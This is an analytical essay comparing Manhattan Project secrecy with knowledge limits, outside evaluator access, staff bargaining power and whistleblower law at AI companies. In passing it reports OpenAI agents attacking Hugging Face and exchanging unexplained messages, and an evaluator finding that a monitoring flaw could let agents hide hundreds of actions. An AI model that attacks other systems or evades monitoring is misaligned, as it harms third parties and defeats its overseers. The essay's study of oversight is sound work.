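General Groves applied compartmentalization to almost every part of the Manhattan Project. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, people could have only the classified information their jobs required. Where possible, managers were to put workers in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers to hide what the materials were for. Groves called the policy "the very heart of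 security". He also thought it made people more efficient, because they would "stick to their knitting".

At Oak Ridge, about 10,000 young women ran the machines that separated uranium-235, which a bomb needs, from uranium-238. Managers gave them no hint of what the work was for, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*. Officials gave employees at the plant a plausible but false explanation, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. Ruth Huddleston, one of the operators, found out when her supervisor announced the bombing of Hiroshima and told the women they had helped make the bomb, according to Blue Ridge Country's *Girl Power, Circa 1940*. A chemist at Oak Ridge had realized that her work was atomic but did not know the rest, according to The Marginalian (2013).

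The scientists in Chicago knew they were helping to build an atomic bomb, but they had limited information about the bomb itself. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. They excluded military weapons, production reactors and the project's schedule, and named the people at each laboratory who could exchange the rest. These limits help explain why the Franck committee underestimated the first bombs.

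Los Alamos was partly an exception, because Oppenheimer insisted that its scientists had to talk to one another. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, they could read any document that would help them work better or keep secrets more easily, and nobody regulated their conversations. Oppenheimer also started a weekly colloquium. When Groves complained that it covered too much of the project, they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed this information.

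Knowledge alone does not explain who objected. Most of the objections came from Chicago, where the scientists knew less about the atomic bomb than those at Los Alamos but had more time to think about it.

Congress knew even less than the scientists. In 1944 Stimson and his colleagues briefed seven congressional leaders, who promised to get the money approved without revealing its purpose. The next year Representative Albert Engel, who had heard rumours of waste, demanded to know more before he would support further funds. Five members of the House Appropriations Committee then visited Oak Ridge and came back convinced that the army had spent the money well. To raise a concern with almost any member of Congress, a scientist would first have had to reveal that the project existed.

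### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, learned something that removed his reason for working on the bomb. He described this in his 1985 essay *Leaving the bomb project*, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints in part as *Rotblat Account*.

Rotblat had joined because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first and wanted the Allies to be able to deter Hitler from using it. In early 1944 Allied intelligence still suggested the German programme might be well advanced. That March, Groves came to dinner at the house of James Chadwick, the head of the British team, where Rotblat was living. As Rotblat remembered it, Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked him, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany.

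In late 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he asked to leave. In remarks reproduced in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said that they had abandoned it "a long time before" and that he had stayed only in case they found a shortcut.

When Chadwick passed on the request, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed him a thick file of allegations that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been meeting someone in Santa Fe for reasons unrelated to the project. Chadwick had approved the meetings, but they broke a security rule. The file also contained dated conversations that Rotblat could easily show were invented, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless.

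He nevertheless insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed with Chadwick on a cover story, that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared from the train between Washington and New York, and he never recovered it.

This account depends largely on Rotblat's memory after forty years, and he admitted that he could not vouch for Groves's exact words. In *Joseph Rotblat (1908-2005)*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb.

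The cover story for Rotblat's departure was that he had gone home for family reasons, so the project faced no protest when he left. Probably few colleagues would have followed him anyway. In conversations before and after he left, some told him that they had stayed to see whether the theory worked, or because they thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers, and he thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work. Still, the cover story kept those who had joined because of Germany from hearing his reasons when he left, more than four months before Germany surrendered.

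### How secrecy weakens objections

People cannot object to a danger they do not know about. The operators at Oak Ridge could not judge whether the United States should use a weapon they had never heard of. Compartmentalization can also hide a danger from people who each know part of it. Szilard, who was hardly a neutral witness, told Congress after the war that the project could have had uranium-235 for bombs eighteen months earlier, but "the two two's were in a different compartment". He was describing a missed opportunity, but people can miss a danger in the same way. Even at Boeing, which had no such secrecy rules, nobody who could order a change put together the three important facts about MCAS.

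Something similar may have happened at OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says one team noticed as early as May that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand why this mattered. There is no evidence that secrecy inside the company caused this.

Secrecy also makes it hard for people with doubts to find out whether others share them. Groves's security staff placed undercover agents in the project's offices, laboratories and plants, and military authorities stopped Szilard's petition at Oak Ridge. A worker who cannot discuss the project with colleagues may assume she is the only one worried about it.

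When someone objects, leaders can reply that she lacks the full picture, and she cannot check whether this is true. Oppenheimer said something like this to Teller, although his own panel had also lacked the full picture when it advised on the use of the bomb. At his 1954 security hearing, he said that its members "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". The Interim Committee still took their advice, which agreed with its own.

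### The case for secrecy

Leaders who say that objectors don't have all the relevant information may still be right. The Chicago scientists did not have the intelligence that Truman's advisers had. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and Stalin had secretly promised in February 1945 to join the war against Japan after Germany's defeat. Without such information, nobody in Chicago could estimate how close Japan was to surrender or how many people an invasion would kill. The Franck committee admitted that it could not speak with authority on national and international policy. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995) notes that Groves understood the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many parts of the project.

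But critics of the bombing have since used some of the missing information, including the decoded messages and Stalin's promise, to argue that Japan might have surrendered without it. An objector who lacks some of the facts could have a stronger case than she realizes. The Franck committee's main argument, about an arms race, also depended mostly on physics and industry, which its members understood well.

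The better argument for Groves's policy is that the project did have spies. The Soviet Union had sources in the laboratories at Berkeley, Chicago and Los Alamos, and investigators found about a hundred instances of espionage across the project. Some of the most damaging leaks came from Los Alamos, where discussion was freest. There, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed on details of the bomb's design without knowing about each other. Fuchs worked on the design himself, though, and would have known much of it under stricter rules.

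Some scientists who disliked the policy eventually accepted it. Franck said in September 1945 that the army had been right to be unrelenting, though at a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time. The physicist Edward Condon, however, left Los Alamos after a month, saying that the policy meant working "with three hands tied behind your back".

AI companies have similar reasons for secrecy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) lists some of them. The weights of an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and a thief could sell them, misuse them or pass them to a foreign government. Even staff who want to slow AI development have reason to protect these secrets, because a company that loses its lead through theft will find it harder to pause.

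### What staff at AI companies can know

Less is public about how AI companies divide knowledge among their staff than about how Groves did. The best-documented example is the design, or architecture, of OpenAI's models, which the Hindustan Times article on the October 2026 dismissals described as one of the company's most closely guarded secrets. But Balesni could argue against less visible designs in a company Slack channel of about two dozen people. Meta has gone further, at least for its research on teenagers, which it moved into a single team after Haugen's leak.

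On this evidence, OpenAI's researchers were much freer than the workers at Oak Ridge, because they knew about the danger and could discuss it with colleagues. But they could not show their evidence to anyone outside the company without permission. When Pachocki called a press report about the design of GPT-6 Astra "confused", the public had no way to tell who was right.

Even Google's executives will not know how the military uses Gemini on classified networks, according to The Next Web, because they cannot see users' questions, the model's answers or the decisions users make as a result. The staff who opposed the contract warned that harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Liguori said managers had mainly responded by encouraging staff to trust the company's leaders to sign good contracts.

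That is a weaker answer than Groves could have given, because he did know more than his staff. Google's leaders know what the contract permits, but they will not see whether the Pentagon keeps to it. Military lawyers and some members of Congress can see classified work, so it has some supervision, but the engineers who best understand how Gemini fails will not see its failures in that work.

### What outside evaluators could see in autumn 2026

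Staff at AI companies might be able to take their concerns to external evaluators, who have access to test a company's models or safety practices. Until recently, these evaluators had little freedom. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that evaluators needed its approval to publish results from tests done before a model's release. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

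After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic let evaluators in on new terms.

| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | One researcher from each | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal code and documents, always with an escort | Roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
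| What the company can withhold | Not published | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architectures | Information it withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, apart from the excluded subjects | Staff approved by OpenAI, which must be involved before any substantive talk with others |
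| Publication | A broad summary, with redactions the evaluators could not disclose | No company veto, and METR can publicly dispute redactions | Two reports, in which Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one of the faults found in the summer exercise could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed the faults in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Because the evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redacted material independently, readers of the summary could not judge how important that material was.

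METR had little time for its separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the team had six days on site and so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which the team considered much less reliable than human researchers.

Anthropic's terms were more generous. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the company could require only narrow redactions, and that METR could publicly question those redactions without revealing what they covered. But only METR had this level of access. SecureBio, which was reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, still needed approval to publish.

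Anthropic excluded model architectures because it thought they had a high risk of leaking. This is a serious gap because architecture was what worried Balesni and Korbak. METR does not need to know how the company designed a model to test whether the finished model's written reasoning matches what it does. But it cannot warn against a design Anthropic has not disclosed to it, and by the time there is a model to test, the company has already paid to train it.

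OpenAI's November agreements covered METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a different task. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said the four would get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code and training data. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four had access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such work, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators could ask to speak to staff it had not already approved.

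The rules on contact may be a bigger obstacle for an employee with a concern than the missing Slack messages. If she approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with her, so the company will probably learn who she is. According to thezvi, Apollo also cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This makes some sense because employees can be mistaken, and Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. But the arrangement resembles the 1943 agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos, under which only named people could exchange information.

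### Checking facts without publishing secrets

Someone who raises an objection while working on a secret project needs a way to prove her facts without making them public. A cleared auditor, an outsider with permission to see the secrets, could help. Suppose an engineer says that her company switched off its monitoring during a training run, and her managers deny it. The auditor could read the logs and publish whether she was right, without describing the model. Her managers could then no longer dismiss her by saying that she didn't have all the facts. An auditor with access to several teams might also notice a danger that each team knows only part of. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), only Groves knew about the whole Manhattan Project.

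Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike banks, AI companies choose their own evaluators and can stop inviting them, which gives the evaluators a reason not to be too critical.

Cleared auditors would probably need to see architectures too. As a compromise, two or three of them could read the designs on the company's premises and publish only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether the next model will write down less of its reasoning. A leak would still be possible, but few people could cause one. Companies could also let auditors state in every report that they had removed information, and roughly what kind. Rivals would learn very little from this.

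Korbak wanted companies to set clear rules for how staff can talk to auditors. Clear rules would help staff who are now afraid to talk to any outsider, but the content of the rules matters as much as their clarity. OpenAI's terms for Apollo are fairly clear, but they still discourage employees from approaching Apollo in private. Anthropic's approach is better because it lists the subjects staff must not discuss and leaves them free to discuss the rest, so an employee can work out whether a conversation is allowed. In October METR also asked companies to allow private interviews with staff. Companies worry that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals, but they could reduce that risk by requiring company-owned devices and on-site work, as OpenAI did in the summer.

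Google's staff would not learn from any of this how the Pentagon uses Gemini. Google cannot admit an auditor to a classified network, because only the government can grant clearance. The Pentagon would therefore choose its own auditors unless Congress or another independent body appointed them.

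## What gives objecting staff bargaining power

Managers may want to go ahead with a project even after an auditor confirms that an objecting engineer has her facts right. Whether they go ahead depends partly on how much damage a fight with their staff would do and how much they value the project.

### A bargaining model

In the formal model of exit and voice, an employer gives way when losing the objectors would cost more than giving way (L > C). When the dispute is about a project, it helps to split both sides into parts. Leaders give way when

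N × R + D > V − A

- N is the number of people the leaders expect to leave if the project continues and to stay if it stops.
- R is the average cost of replacing one of them, including the work that nobody does in the meantime.
- D is the expected damage with customers, regulators and the public, meaning the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.
- V is the project's value to the organization, including later business it may lead to and any penalty for pulling out.
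- A is the value of the best alternative, such as moving the same staff to other work.

N excludes people who have already resigned, because stopping the project won't bring them back. Their resignations matter only as a sign of how many others might follow. An engineer who convinces her managers that a product will fail lowers V, so she may win without threatening anything. The model leaves out the leaders' own consciences and their reluctance to look weak in front of their staff.

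### Project Maven in numbers

Nobody outside Google knows how its leaders weighed Maven, but the emails that The Intercept published give the expected revenue. The rest of this example assumes that Google's gain from Maven over the next-best use of the same staff was 20 per cent of Maven's revenue, that 1 per cent of the people who signed the letter would leave if the project continued, and that each would cost $500,000 to replace.

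The last figure matters most. Doteveryone (2019), a British think tank, put the cost of losing a technology worker at £30,000, or about $40,000. That is probably much too low for Google. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cites a *New York Times* report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year.

| | Expected revenue | V − A | N × R | D needed for leaders to yield |
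|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, signed contract only | $15 million | $3 million | 40 people, $20 million | None |
| Maven, plus three years at $250 million | $765 million | $153 million | 40 people, $20 million | $133 million |
| Gemini contract, 2026 | $200 million | $40 million | 10 people, $5 million | $35 million |

If Google's leaders considered only the signed contract, the prospect of 40 resignations was enough to justify dropping it. If they expected $250 million a year, the cost of those resignations equalled about an eighth of what they would be giving up. To justify withdrawing, they would have had to expect another $133 million of damage, about 0.12 per cent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue. A modest loss of customers or recruits could have cost that much.

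The sales team was looking beyond the first contract. Aileen Black wrote that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's cloud security certification, which she called "priceless". A month after the news broke, the Pentagon gave Maven another $100 million. But the $250 million may have been the Pentagon's whole budget for Maven, and Google remained free to seek other defence work, so it probably gave up less than the amount in the second row. The result also depends on the cost of replacing staff. At Doteveryone's figure, 40 resignations would have cost $1.6 million, less than even the small contract was worth.

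The third row uses the ceiling of Google's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon and the same assumptions. Far fewer people had signed the letter, so the expected cost of losing staff fell to $5 million, while the contract's value rose. For the threat to work by itself, each of the ten departing employees would have had to cost $4 million to replace. That is conceivable for the best AI researchers, but not for most of Google's engineers.

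After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Google could also suffer by refusing a contract. That threat added to V, but the table leaves it out.

### How hard the objectors are to replace

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, reviewed activism by AI researchers and tech workers from 2013 to 2019 and compared it with five factors that studies of unions associate with bargaining power. He found that most favoured AI staff. Their employers depended on skilled people who were hard to replace, sold products that needed constant maintenance, and often relied on the goodwill of ordinary consumers. Staff were also fairly willing to act together. However, few had unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many quiet. In 2019, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind seemed to agree that staff had bargaining power, saying that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there were too few of them.

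Belfield was less confident about the future. He expected universities to train more AI specialists, though demand might grow just as fast. He thought that staff would lose bargaining power if companies moved from research towards applying existing methods, and that newcomers might share fewer values than people who had attended the same small conferences for years. He also warned that a rival network in favour of military work might become the more united one. Five years later, *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) repeated his argument about scarce talent and still cited Maven as a notable success. The more recent Gemini contract suggests that his doubts were justified.

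Some evidence suggests that AI staff do leave. In Doteveryone's *Tech workers call time on moving fast and breaking things* (2019), 59 per cent of the AI workers surveyed in the UK had worked on products they thought might harm society, and 27 per cent of those had quit over it. That is about 16 per cent of all the AI workers surveyed, compared with 5 per cent of tech workers in general. Belfield called the survey small-scale.

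Colleagues may well do the work that an objector refuses. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) described a paper by researchers in Oslo based on a 2024 survey of 421 developers. More than half regretted the social impact of something they had worked on for their current employer, yet about three-quarters would implement a feature that restricted certain human freedoms, according to IT Brew. If each developer has a one-in-four chance of refusing, independently of the others, a manager who asks five will be refused by all of them about once in a thousand times. Staff can change those odds by agreeing beforehand to refuse together, which is one reason petitions and unions matter.

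The most detailed evidence on individual objectors comes from *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 115 survey responses about ethical concerns from software engineers, collected in the summer of 2022, and interviews with 21 of the respondents. The study recruited people who had such concerns, so it can't show how common the concerns are, and it relies on the engineers' own accounts. In these accounts, the effect of leaving depended on who left. One respondent turned down a contract, and the company hired someone else. Another was the only person on the team with serious programming skills and thought the project could not have survived without them. A contractor heard that the client had cancelled the project after he quit.

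The size of the request mattered too. When an engineer reported a possible fault in safety software for construction cranes, the company investigated eagerly and found a data entry error. When another engineer objected to a feature that would wrongly deny people flood insurance, the client told him to build it anyway, and his manager threatened to fire him. An employee of a payday lender saw no point in objecting, because the founders could only have agreed by closing the business. In the model's terms, the crane company lost almost nothing by agreeing, while the lender would have lost all of V.

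Widder and colleagues also criticized Belfield for treating AI workers as a single organized community. Several of their interviewees worked on AI, but none described themselves as organized. Most were contractors or worked outside the big technology companies. Some had dependants, and one interviewee said that Indian engineers on US work visas often have little time to find another job before they must leave the country. Scarce skills give workers less bargaining power if they can't afford to go a month without pay.

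### Whether a rival will take up the work

Google's staff won even though the company had rivals for Maven from the beginning. Black described the bidding as a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights", and another email named Amazon as a competitor. A rival ready to take over a project mostly reduces the good done by stopping it, and does less to weaken the staff's bargaining power.

Rivals that have already signed are more of a problem for objectors. They make the company look ordinary, which lowers D. In a race, they can also raise V, the project's apparent value, because leaders who think a competitor will gain a lasting advantage also count the harm of falling behind.

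Staff can avoid both problems by organizing across an industry. In December 2016, after Donald Trump talked of registering Muslims, tech workers launched a pledge not to build databases that singled out people by religion or national origin. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) reports that 2,843 people signed. Before the pledge, Twitter was the only large technology company that had publicly opposed a registry. Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft, IBM and others then made similar commitments, and each announcement made the next one easier. The administration did not pursue a registry, though it may have had other reasons. The companies also gave up little, since nobody had yet asked them to build one.

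### Whether outsiders with power are listening

Amazon's staff needed outside pressure to win a concession. In June 2018, 500 employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police, citing a report by the American Civil Liberties Union. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use two years later, while millions of people were protesting against the murder of George Floyd, and made it indefinite in May 2021. Boag and colleagues credit years of research and activism with making the moratorium look like the safe choice by 2020. The employees and researchers had a specific demand ready when the company needed something to concede.

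OpenAI and Google are a closer comparison because they signed Pentagon deals within about two months of each other in 2026. Nolan reported that OpenAI's deal set off staff protests, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Google's contract attracted less attention, and Google conceded nothing. OpenAI signed first, directly after Anthropic refused, so customers had an obvious alternative.

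Companies that sell mainly to governments have less to fear from the public. Palantir kept its contract with US immigration authorities even though, according to its chief executive, Alex Karp, some of his favourite employees had left over it.

### Whether a manager can overrule the objector

Belfield also described AI staff as "veto players", a term from political science for people whose agreement a change requires. In his account, widespread military work on AI needed the consent of the government, the companies' managers and their employees, and many employees were withholding theirs. The 2026 contract showed that this claim was too strong, because it went ahead with the agreement of the Pentagon and Google's managers but without that of hundreds of employees. Staff could make the contract more difficult for Google, but the company did not need their consent to sign it.

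Sign-off authority is different because it doesn't depend on N or R, as long as nobody else can sign. At Thiokol, McDonald's superior could.

AI companies' ethics staff have generally lacked that authority. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study of 25 ethics workers, found that they struggled to get their concerns prioritized in companies where power centred on product launches. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some, but varying, authority to intervene on ethical grounds. Companies can also easily remove the people who lead ethics work. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) notes that Google fired Timnit Gebru while she was trying to publish a paper critical of large language models, and that Microsoft laid off an ethics team.

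Unions can sometimes win enforceable rules instead. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement bars Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI and from using AI-generated text to reduce their credit or pay. Those rules protect the writers themselves, whereas engineers who object to a weapon want to protect strangers. There is some precedent for that too, since Los Angeles teachers included green space for children and a legal defence fund for immigrant parents among their strike demands in 2018.

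### Organizing and the fear of retaliation

A threat to leave works only if enough people join it, and most tech workers have never made one. Boag and colleagues classified 150 collective actions over ethical issues up to 2021, using a public archive built mainly from English-language news reports. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions and only 11 were protest strikes. The archive would miss disputes that staff settled privately. Boag and colleagues cite a rule from the union organizer Jane McAlevey, "High concession costs require high power". Under that rule, a petition can win a minor concession but will rarely stop a project that leaders value highly. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) discusses Maven alongside Project Nimbus, the Israeli cloud contract that hundreds of Google and Amazon workers have opposed since 2021 without ending it.

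Organizing has become harder since Maven. For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 worker-organizers from 28 US workplaces. They found that unstable jobs and workforces split between employees and contractors hindered organizing, and they noted that retaliation, including firings, had become more common. US labour law adds to the difficulty, because a union usually has to win a majority at each company separately. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and the team left out some results that employers could use against unions, so their account may be incomplete and sympathetic to organizers.

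How likely is retaliation? The largest recent survey is ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023), from a US organization that promotes corporate ethics programmes. Between August 2022 and January 2023 it surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries. The global medians were:

- 65 per cent had seen misconduct at work in the past year
- 72 per cent of those had reported it
- 46 per cent of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation

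US retaliation figures vary widely between editions. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) gave 44 per cent, up from 22 per cent in 2013. EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics' *Workplace Retaliation* (2022), a briefing by the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, quotes 79 per cent for 2020 from the same survey series. Retaliation probably did not almost double in about three years. ECI had changed its questions, so the editions are hard to compare.

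The surveys also record what employees perceived, and an employee may wrongly blame a bad review on a complaint. They cover reports of broken rules or laws, while the Google protesters objected to something legal. Even so, an engineer deciding whether to sign a letter will act on the risk she perceives. If half the people who might sign expect punishment and stay silent, the leaders will underestimate N.

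### Why staff power is not a safeguard by itself

Staff can have bargaining power whether or not they are right. Those whose scarce skills let them stop a dangerous project could also force a cautious board to continue one, much as OpenAI's staff helped force their board to take Altman back in 2023. Employees who own shares may gain from going faster. Staff who oppose a project can also be mistaken about the danger, as the biologists who called for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 largely were.

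Secretly doing poor work is a much riskier way for staff to use this power than openly demanding a test, because it gives a single engineer a veto that nobody can examine or correct. A few of Widder's respondents did poor work in secret on projects they disliked, including one who built a deliberately bad tool for getting past spam filters. Suppose instead that staff openly ask for a test of a $30 million project, and have a 20 per cent chance of being right that it will cause a $100 million accident. A $2 million test that settled the question would be worth its cost.

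| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Go ahead | $30 million − 0.2 × $100 million = $10 million |
| Stop | $0 |
| Review first, and go ahead only if the staff are wrong | 0.8 × $30 million − $2 million = $22 million |

The review is the best choice even though the staff are probably wrong, and conceding it costs the leaders much less than conceding a cancellation. The figures include harm to the public as if the company paid for it. If the company would bear only $5 million of the accident's cost, going ahead would be worth $29 million to its leaders, and the staff would need bargaining power to get the review.

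## Legal protection for staff who object

Most American employers can dismiss a worker for almost any reason, so an engineer who objects to a project risks her job unless a law protects what she did. Congress has passed separate whistleblower laws for separate industries, often after a scandal, but no general one. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces the two main whistleblower laws for finance to the collapse of the energy company Enron and the 2008 financial crisis.

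### The parts of a whistleblower law

Most of these laws have the same five parts:

- a protected disclosure, the kind of information an employee may report, usually evidence that the company broke a law
- a permitted recipient, such as a regulator, a member of Congress or the employee's own manager
- a ban on retaliation against an employee who gives that information to that recipient
- a burden of proof, the rule on who must show why the company punished her, and how convincingly
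- a remedy, such as getting the job back with the lost pay

An employee who reports a real crime to a newspaper may get no legal protection, because newspapers are usually not permitted recipients of such reports.

The burden of proof matters because a company can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and her colleagues point out that almost nobody outside the company could prove retaliation in such a case.

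Many whistleblower laws make it easier for employees to prove retaliation. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an engineer's complaint contributed to her dismissal, and a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway for missing deadlines. If she had to prove that she would otherwise have kept her job, she would lose, because the chance of that is only 40 per cent. Under the US aviation statute, she has to show only that the complaint was more likely than not a "contributing factor", and 60 per cent is enough. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts attach no exact number to that phrase, but lawyers often read it as about 75 per cent, so the company's 60 per cent would be too low and she would win.

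Most whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, but many dangerous projects are legal, so staff who object to them may not be protected. The FAA's draft review of MCAS found no breach of FAA rules, and nobody claimed that Project Maven was a crime. The AI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 raised this problem, writing that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

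### Boeing, Thiokol and Facebook

Boeing staff who object can seek protection under the U.S. *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* (2000), known as AIR21. It originally named only airlines and their contractors, so a manufacturer's employees had to argue that their company counted as a contractor. Ewbank and Pierson raised their concerns before Congress added manufacturers in December 2020.

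The act now protects an employee who reports an actual or alleged violation of federal aviation safety rules to the company or the federal government. If the company retaliates, she has 90 days to complain to the Labor Department. The department can order the company to reinstate her with back pay and compensation, and the company must take her back while it contests the order. The act does not expressly protect someone who refuses to work because of a safety violation, according to the Teamsters' *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry*.

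Aviation has so many safety rules that an engineer can often describe a danger as a violation. The engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015 could have alleged that Boeing had rated the failure too low under FAA guidance, and the allegation would not have had to be correct. Ewbank's complaint, that a manager refused to add an optional safety feature, is harder to bring under the act.

Thiokol's engineers had no comparable legal protection in January 1986. AIR21 came 14 years later and would not have helped them, because NASA, not the FAA, set the rules for the shuttle. McDonald got his job back because members of Congress threatened Thiokol's contracts. A later law for employees of defence and NASA contractors would suit his case much better, since it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if no one broke a rule.

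Haugen used securities law, which protects people who report that a company has deceived its investors, so she had to present a concern about users' safety as a complaint that Facebook had misled its shareholders. Two statutes apply. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 may protect employees of listed companies who report securities fraud or breaches of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards for people who bring information to the SEC, and the agency's rules forbid companies from stopping them. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025.

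This protected her dealings with the SEC much better than those with the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the press, ruling against two Boeing auditors who had lost their jobs after talking to a Seattle newspaper.

Securities law has become more useful to staff at AI companies since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. If the company told investors its models were under control, researchers who knew otherwise could report it. Securities law would not cover reports of a danger that the company had described honestly in its filings.

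### Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

Contracts can silence staff as effectively as the fear of dismissal. A confidentiality agreement bars an employee from revealing the company's secrets, and a non-disparagement agreement bars her from criticizing it, even if she uses only public information.

In 2024, Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, putting shares worth nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and her colleagues. When the terms became public, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce them. It also released former employees from their non-disparagement promises, except where the promise bound both sides.

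OpenAI withdrew the terms because of bad publicity, and no court had ruled on them. As Bullock and Arnold note, the law that allowed OpenAI to propose them did not change, so another AI company could have done the same. They think courts might refuse to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of a lawsuit could still keep her quiet. Two years later, Liguori found a lifelong ban on criticism in her DeepMind contract.

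### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the act covers what these companies must publish and report, but it also protects some of their employees.

The strongest protection is for a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not have.

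A covered employee can report two things. One is a violation of the act. The other is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, which need not involve any lawbreaking. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model that:

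- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, so this part of the act does not protect an employee who objects to how the Pentagon lawfully uses a model.

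A covered employee can take her report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate. Her company may not use a contract to stop her. The list does not include the press, outside evaluators or state legislators, although the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and must send those who do monthly updates on its response.

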